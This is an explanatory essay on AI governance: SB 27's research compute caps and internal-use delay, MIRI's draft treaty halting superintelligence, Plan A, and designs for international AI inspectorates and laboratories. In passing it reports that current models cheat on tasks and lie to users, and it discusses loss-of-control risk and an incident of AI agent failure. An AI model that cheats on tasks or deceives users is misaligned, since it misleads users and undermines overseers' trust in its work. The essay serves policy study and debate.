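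The estimate assumes that the cap applies from January and that companies obey it. No legislature could act that quickly, so the companies would have to start voluntarily. The estimate also depends on the group's view that very little time is left. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that one of the group's forecasters has a median date of May 2027 for an AI that can fully automate AI research, and the others have medians later that year.

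A developer with one million H100-equivalents makes the effect easier to see. At 64%, capabilities research uses 640,000 of them. At 15%, it uses 150,000, so the cap frees 490,000 for other purposes and divides research compute by about 4.3. Parrack's earlier estimate implied that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute:

√4.3 ≈ 2.1

Under the square-root rule, research would run at a little under half its former speed, so a year's work would take about two years. This fits the estimate of a year's delay if the intelligence explosion would otherwise be about a year away. The check is rough because the rule is uncertain.

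The cap is a percentage, however, and the fleet keeps growing. Research is back to 640,000 H100-equivalents once 15% of the fleet equals that number:

640,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4.27 million

If the fleet grows 3.3-fold a year, like world capacity, the company gets there in:

log(4.27) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months

If the fleet only doubles each year, it takes about 25 months. The cap still has an effect after that point, because without it the company would have 2.7 million H100-equivalents on research. But holding research at 150,000 would require lowering the cap to about 4.5% after one year of 3.3-fold growth, and continuing to lower it after that. A percentage cap also gives a company a reason to buy chips, because for every 100 it adds for any purpose, it can use 15 more for research.

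In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, which would bring in revenue and make the cap easier for companies to accept. But giving it to customers may be a mistake, judging by an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones better services.

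In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This result counts against pacing, but the model limits in advance how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is poor evidence about a long slowdown. The results also depend on an assumption about how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, which is what people in this debate disagree about most.

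### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The AI Futures Project advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, so the AI Futures Project's own analysis of it comes from a supporter, though a fairly critical one.

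The bill covers "very large frontier developers". These are companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From 1 April 2027 they would face two limits:

- A research compute cap would set the maximum share of compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and the running of AI agents.
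- An internal-use delay would apply to each model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counted from the last change to its parameters. During that time the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

The bill doesn't yet give the percentage for the cap or the length of the delay, and its effect depends almost entirely on those two numbers. A cap of 60% would barely affect the imaginary company above, while a cap of 15% would cut its research compute by three-quarters.

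Companies would also publish monthly reports covering their models' capabilities, how they allocate compute, and surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. It could therefore tighten the rules as fleets grew, but that decision would be difficult for an agency that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

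Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, doubted the percentage caps but supported other parts of the bill. Becker's SB 27 is one of several bills, including AB 1, introduced the same day, which would put embedded evaluators inside frontier developers, and SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

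California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Most California laws take effect in the January after they pass, and an earlier date usually requires a two-thirds vote in both houses, so an April start is ambitious. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft of a federal Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

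### Weaknesses in the bill

Lifland and colleagues think the exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP is the most serious flaw. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same training compute, so they believe a new model just below the limit can probably already beat the larger, several-month-old model that the internal-use delay would allow. A company could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use it for research the same day. If research with such models also falls outside the cap, the company could escape both the delay and the cap. It might fall outside the law altogether, because only spending on larger models counts towards the $1 billion test. Legislators could fix this by removing the exemption, and the $1 billion test would still protect small companies.

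The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones rated at twice as many operations a second. Counting each older chip as one unit, the company has 300,000 units in total. Some research depends more on memory than on raw speed, so assume that both kinds of chip do it equally well. The company would report using 15% of its compute for research if it did the work on 45,000 older chips, but 30% if it used 45,000 newer ones. A company with only one type of chip can't do this, so the rule is unfair as well as easy to game. Standard conversion ratios based on real performance would help.

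Independent verification of the reports doesn't start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator has no power to audit before then. A fleet that grows 3.3-fold a year would be about six times as large by then. Under a 15% cap, the million-chip company's research compute would have returned to its level before the cap about three months before the first required audit. If the legislature passes both bills, the embedded evaluators in AB 1 might notice a false report sooner.

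A developer could also move research outside the company. A start-up could rent the developer's newest model and use it for AI research without delay, and none of that work would count towards the developer's cap. The developer could later buy the results or the start-up itself. A rule that covered all customers who do AI research would close this gap, but it would require the developer to work out what its customers are doing and would burden academics and small companies that the bill does not otherwise affect.

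The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day or, if higher, a percentage of worldwide annual revenue that is also left unspecified. The 490,000 H100-equivalents that the example company would have to take off research cost about $23.5 million a day to rent at $2 an hour each, so a fine of $1 million a day would add little to that cost. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 1% of revenue would be $200 million a day.

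## The case for an international halt

Supporters of pacing want developers to slow down, while supporters of a halt want them to stop until someone can show that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would be safe to build. The two positions overlap a little, since Lifland and colleagues suggest a pause as the simplest way to start pacing, with companies using all their compute to serve customers. But they intend this pause only as a stopgap until better rules are ready, whereas a halt could last for decades.

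The best-known public call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is short and doesn't specify what governments would measure, inspect or punish, which makes it easier for such a wide range of people to agree on it.

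The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, which the US and China would lead. The AI Futures Project calls a full halt of this kind "Plan S".

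### The argument for stopping

The argument starts from the fact that researchers can't read a trained model's parameters well enough to explain why it made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They expect harder problems in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake. The behaviour of current models is good evidence that today's methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that several more years of research would fail to fix them.

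The case for a halt doesn't require certainty, however. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one, since governments go to great lengths to avoid far smaller risks from nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Some supporters of pacing seem willing to accept more risk. One option from Lifland and colleagues is a legal limit on the risk that AI companies create, and their example is 1% existential risk per month. Over a year, that adds up to:

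1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Scher and colleagues also argue that the halt has to come early and cover every country. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger may not see them until a dangerous model already exists. If only one country stops, another takes the lead. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so competitors would probably catch up even sooner under a moratorium in California alone, as in SB 11.

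Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. He disagrees with MIRI mainly because he thinks developers can build the technology safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if those developers stopped. Some developers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI systems may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it, while more capable systems would be better at the research but also more dangerous.

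The AI Futures Project is closer to MIRI in its view of the danger. Its main objection to a full halt is that the halt would probably collapse before anyone solved the problem.

### Limits on training

The draft's main limits depend on the size of a training run. The costs below assume, as before, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Training run | Rule | Approximate cost at the lower limit |
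|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | – |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report code and data in advance; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; use only approved techniques | $14,000 |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model | Prohibited | $140,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, any training | Prohibited | $1.4 million |

These limits are far below the thresholds in current law. The EU's duties begin at ten times the compute at which the draft bans training, and the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from earlier sections would be at 36 times the draft's limit.

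Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly but, like Heim and Koessler, settle for compute as a proxy. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used to train strong models of mid-2025, such as V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They didn't expect models trained below the limit with the algorithms of the time to be dangerous, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved.

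The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from substantially improving models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them, which no treaty could recall.

Training runs under 10^22 FLOP had so far produced harmless models. The limit is also high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s. In an emergency, an international technical body could tighten the thresholds for up to 30 days, after which the US and China would both have to agree to keep the changes. The body could also exempt specialised projects, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

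### Control of chips and research

A ban on large training runs only works if nobody can hide the chips. Article V therefore requires states to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, register it, and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. For comparison, the American remote-access rule of November 2026 applies from about 760 H100s.

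Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. They assume that each chip performs 990 trillion useful 8-bit operations a second, half its peak rate:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 100 times as long, which is about two years, or almost five at the slower rate used for the costs above. Someone could therefore complete a small run on unregistered chips, but a prohibited one would be impractically slow.

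Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

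Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories, which would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track their output. Sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement would be denied by default. This gives countries a reason to join, since only members could own the chips in large numbers. Inspectors would check how members used their chips, and any facility they couldn't verify would have to switch its chips off.

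Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI across scattered sites or otherwise evade the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Member states would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned part. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't improve general abilities.

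### What happens after a breach

A state accused of breaking the agreement would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the US and China, could then order more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Because the Council acts only by consensus, the US or China could veto a short-notice inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it broke the rules. The permanent inspectors at registered sites and each country's own intelligence services would help, but a serious dispute between the US and China would probably end up outside the Council.

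Article XII provides for this by letting any member with credible evidence act alone. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. After that it could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, as long as the attack was necessary and proportionate. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a run that its developer considered harmless could be grounds for action. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might find that promise hard to keep after losing a data centre.

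The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that its methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. A state could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or destroy its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

### Two alternatives to a full stop

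*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025, chapter 8) would prohibit the runaway development of superintelligence but regulate the general-purpose systems that already exist. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to make. Chips have the advantage that manufacturers can build controls into them. These controls could restrict connections between chips, as Sastry and colleagues also suggest, and could stop a chip after a set number of operations until its user obtained a new licence. They could also keep a model from running faster than a regulator allowed.

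*Keep the Future Human* proposes to cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and the running of a system at 10^20 FLOP per second. The limit on running speed is meant for systems that could think or act too fast for people to supervise. It equals the output of about 250,000 H100s running at their usual rate, so it would affect only enormous systems.

The essay also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, which gives them a reason to build narrower tools. Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for extinction, because nobody could sue afterward, so the proposal also needs the caps.

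The other alternative is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*. The project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported when the plan came out in July. In the scenario, a deal between the US and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of Plan A, the deal begins with both countries declaring their chips and the whole world temporarily stopping the training of new models. When training resumes, frontier developers must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not to the parameters. The two governments then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level, confined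 to guarded data centres, to work on alignment.

| Proposal | Forbids | Permits | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that advances general-purpose AI | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | Registered chips in monitored facilities; approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running a system above 10^20 FLOP a second | General-purpose AI below the caps | Controls built into chips; strict liability for the riskiest systems |
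| Plan A | Capabilities above a shared, rising ceiling | Progress to expert level, then superintelligence once alignment is solved | Published algorithms; audited data centres; a way to destroy compute if the deal fails |

### Lost benefits and banned research

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and end the American lead, but they note that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. This is a good answer for products such as self-driving cars, but not for the benefits a better general-purpose model might have brought.

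Delay also leaves other dangers in place for longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says advanced AI might help reduce the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades, not centuries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and Plan A's supporters say the plan would keep most of AI's benefits because AI at the level of top experts could still transform the economy.

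Both answers assume that superintelligence is near. Alexander concedes that if AI is only going to produce a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology should therefore reject both plans.

The research ban is probably the hardest part of MIRI's draft to accept. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that without one, monitoring would have to become much more intrusive. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model after:

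log(36) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.3 years

As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Aguirre's training cap has the same problem unless regulators keep lowering it. Progress in algorithms can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

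Enforcement might be manageable at the large companies, which employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely different approach to AI without attracting much attention. In the US, a ban on teaching or publishing would also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

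The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. But developers now use models to build their successors, so inspectors would have to check what the permitted models were working on. Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than checking for new training.

Plan A avoids most of the research ban by making companies publish their methods. The two governments would then decide which methods were too dangerous to use. But a state planning to break the deal could collect the forbidden methods and use them all at once.

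### Chips that accumulate during a halt

A halt on training would leave existing chips in place. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s. If all of those chips worked on one job at typical utilization, they could do the arithmetic for a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in roughly 14 hours. Linking that many chips would be very hard in practice, but a state that abandoned a halt would not need years to resume large-scale training.

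MIRI's draft limits this danger by allowing the Council to cap chip production and by banning research into better chips. Scher and colleagues also considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. The researchers decided against it because they think monitoring can work and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

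Under Plan A the problem is much larger, since the world keeps building data centres while it holds back better algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson calculates what would happen if the deal then failed. The world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

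5 × 5 = 25 times as fast in 2033

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast in 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. How much this matters depends on how high the risk was to begin with. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could make possible the very danger it is meant to avoid.

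The plan relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy or disable the other's if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that either country could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work could protect the cheater here, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival could soon rebuild.

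Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could still add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on. However, better algorithms are easier to steal and use in secret than better hardware, and Davidson thinks that getting more capability from extra compute is probably safer for alignment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts part of the criticism. According to *Executive summary*, he argues that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable.

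### Would states keep to a halt?

Scher and colleagues argue that no state gains by building a superintelligence it can't control, so leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to cheat. Their argument depends on leaders accepting MIRI's view of alignment. A president who trusts the country's own engineers to control the system could see the halt as a chance to get ahead. Sanctions might not prevent cheating, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite them.

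Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise by the US and China not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

Even a halt that both countries wanted might not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. According to *Executive summary*, the AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The group would rather use that time to make progress under supervision. It would favour a full halt if it thought the deal would be stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety.

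Secret projects also limit how long any deal can safely last. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. The group estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

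## The case for shared international institutions

MIRI's draft and Plan A would each need a permanent organisation to count chips, inspect data centres and handle disputes. Supporters of shared international institutions think such organisations would be useful even if AI development continues, because AI crosses borders easily. A hospital in Kenya or a criminal in a third country can use a model trained in California.

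*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to control the risks of AI even inside the country that adopts it. Governments also hesitate to regulate when they fear that rivals won't. Many countries that could benefit from AI lack the computing power or trained staff to use it, and developers may refuse to export it to countries whose rules they consider unsuitable.

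The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident made the case for shared international institutions more urgent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. A few days earlier, Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) had called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) pointed out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

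### What a shared body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international bodies and group them into four possible institutions:

- A commission would build scientific consensus on risks and opportunities, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.
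- A collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it.
- A safety project would bring researchers together to work on making AI safe, with shared computing power.

A commission asks very little of governments, since they can ignore its reports. Inspections and joint development ask for much more. The most detailed proposals for these stronger functions follow four designs:

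| Design | Who joins | Who decides | What it controls | Why states would comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | States with large data centres, above all the US and China | A board with seats reserved for the leading AI states | Declared chips and how their owners use them | Access to chips; assurance about rivals |
| Certification | Any state, perhaps starting with a small group | A board of leading AI states, other states and outside experts | Whether each state regulates AI adequately | Access to other members' markets and chips |
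| Open laboratory | States that pay for it | A council of member states | Its own computers and research | Cheaper access to research |
| Exclusive laboratory | Ideally every state | Unsettled | All training above a compute threshold | A share of the benefits and a say in development |

### An inspectorate for data centres

The usual model for such an institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. They declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with each state's records. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to act.

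An AI inspectorate would count chips the way nuclear inspectors count uranium. Its founding treaty could let the agency set the technical limits, which would make them easier to update. This also has a nuclear precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that each country agreed the details of its inspections separately with the IAEA.

However, an inspector can learn more about the intended use of uranium than of a chip. Most power reactors use fuel containing 3–5% of the isotope uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, so a state that enriches far beyond reactor grade gives inspectors reason to suspect a weapons programme. The same AI chip can be used to recommend videos or train a frontier model. Diverting uranium to a bomb also reduces the stockpile, whereas a forbidden training run leaves every chip in place, so inspectors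 would have to check what the chips had been used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers this possible for data centres within a few years, given a serious effort.

The two also age differently. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure fairly stable. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose an inspectorate starts with clusters of 16,000 chips, the size that trained the example model in 65 days. To guard against the same capability five years later, it would have to watch clusters of:

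16,000 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 66 chips

Better chips would lower the number further. Obsolescence does help inspectors in one way, because a hidden stock of chips, unlike hidden uranium, loses its value within years.

Another difference is that governments own or tightly license nuclear material, while five companies own most of the world's AI compute and keep trade secrets on it. A better precedent may be the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead. Its inspectors visit private factories that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, and the owners may shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. The system works reasonably well for ordinary industry but has done worse against governments that cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

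In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the whole process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can independently verify and audit, with reports on compliance. An inspectorate that followed this approach could check a developer's tests and release decisions as well as its hardware, and so learn much more about how the chips were used. These checks would also bring inspectors closer to the algorithms that companies and governments most want to hide.

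The biggest problem with the nuclear analogy is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept full inspections, though each has volunteered some sites. They supported the system because it mainly restrained everyone else. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the US and China, where most frontier developers are. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that a powerful state might use inspections to learn about its rivals' best companies. But it also identifies some common interests, such as keeping smaller groups from threatening the major powers with openly released models.

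A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points to two further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The market for AI is much larger, so states give up more by accepting limits. But unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence that its owner can't control gives no advantage, as Scher and colleagues also argue.

### Certification backed by trade penalties

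Trager and colleagues try to avoid sending international inspectors into frontier companies. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would judge whether the regulators were doing their job. It would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
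2. Each country passes laws that put the standards into effect. In one version, these require licences for frontier models above about 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train with large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has the right laws and can reliably enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
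4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export advanced chips to them.

A licensed data centre couldn't rent chips to an unlicensed developer, so the scheme would include something like Egan and Heim's identity checks. The training limit would now cover many small developers, because 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million at the rates used earlier. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the limit over time.

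Under an optional rule in the design, a country must write the trade penalties into its own law to be certified. Normally, punishing a country that breaks an agreement takes political effort, and each member hopes another will do it. Under this rule, the penalties apply automatically, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. However, if an important market left, others might follow, and the system could break down.

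Financial regulation offers some evidence that this kind of pressure works. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks treat those countries with more suspicion, which raises the cost of doing business there. Pakistan changed its laws to get off one of these lists, the "grey list", and was removed in 2022 after four years. Ho and colleagues note that many countries that aren't full members also adopt the task force's standards.

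AI would be harder to police at the border. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified country's model, and software doesn't pass through customs at all. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to change to deal with software. Their scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government that disliked the standards could avoid them by moving its most advanced project into the defence ministry.

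The trade penalties would also put much more pressure on small countries than on large ones. Malaysia would lose a lot if it could no longer buy advanced chips. If the organisation refused to certify the US, the other members would be expected to stop buying from the companies that supply most of their chips and AI services, which they probably wouldn't do. The scheme could therefore stop developers from moving to countries with lax rules, but it would have little influence over the two countries that matter most at the frontier.

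A small country without the staff to regulate AI could ask the international organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them itself. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, perhaps starting with a small group, but more than three years later no such organisation exists.

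### An open laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has more than 20 member states. Each has one vote on the CERN council and pays according to its national income. The laboratory publishes its results and does no military work. It has no authority over other laboratories and doesn't need any, because countries join to use machines they couldn't afford alone.

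A similar laboratory for AI would have to compete with companies that already spend far more than CERN. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost:

1.74 million × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $30 billion a year

CERN's annual budget is under $2 billion. Governments could jointly raise $30 billion, but OpenAI's computing fleet has kept growing. Open publication would also be riskier than it is in particle physics, where discoveries are of little use to criminals. If a frontier model's parameters were published, anyone could copy them and remove the model's safeguards.

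A laboratory that worked only on safety would avoid some of these problems. It wouldn't need to train the largest models, and it could publish most of its results. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may refuse to give the laboratory the access it would need to their best models, and that it might hire safety researchers who would do more good inside those companies.

### An exclusive laboratory

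Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same level as MIRI's later cap. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue elsewhere.

Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would check each other's enforcement. This would be fairly easy to start because cloud companies already keep records, but companies such as Google that own their chips would need a separate rule. Later, members would track chips in a directory and cut off chip supplies to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

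Researchers at the laboratory would first try to build systems as capable as existing models, using designs they could prove safe. They would build something more capable only if that worked. The site would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries.

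The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, is a poor example of a large project keeping secrets, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A laboratory that held the world's only frontier models would be at least as attractive to spies.

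The proposal sets no voting rule, which is a serious gap because whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor to limit them. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad membership but limited participation in the most sensitive research, so most members would have to trust work they couldn't see. They also admit that a single laboratory could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

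A joint laboratory would end the race only if everyone else stopped. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, credits the global compute cap with keeping the laboratory out of a race. Without a cap, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and its members would press it to keep up. The cap would therefore be the main reason the race ended, while the laboratory would make the cap easier to accept because members could still expect progress. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would agree to the cap, but suggest that the US and a few other countries could start with national bans.

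In 1946 the US proposed a similar plan for nuclear technology to the UN. An Atomic Development Authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. A country behind in AI could raise the same objection if the leader kept its existing models while the laboratory was being set up.

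### The bodies that exist

The organisations that governments have actually created are much weaker than any of these designs:

| Body | Members | Powers | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Publishes assessments; can't demand data, inspect or set rules | Preliminary report in July 2026; brief on the Hugging Face incident in September |
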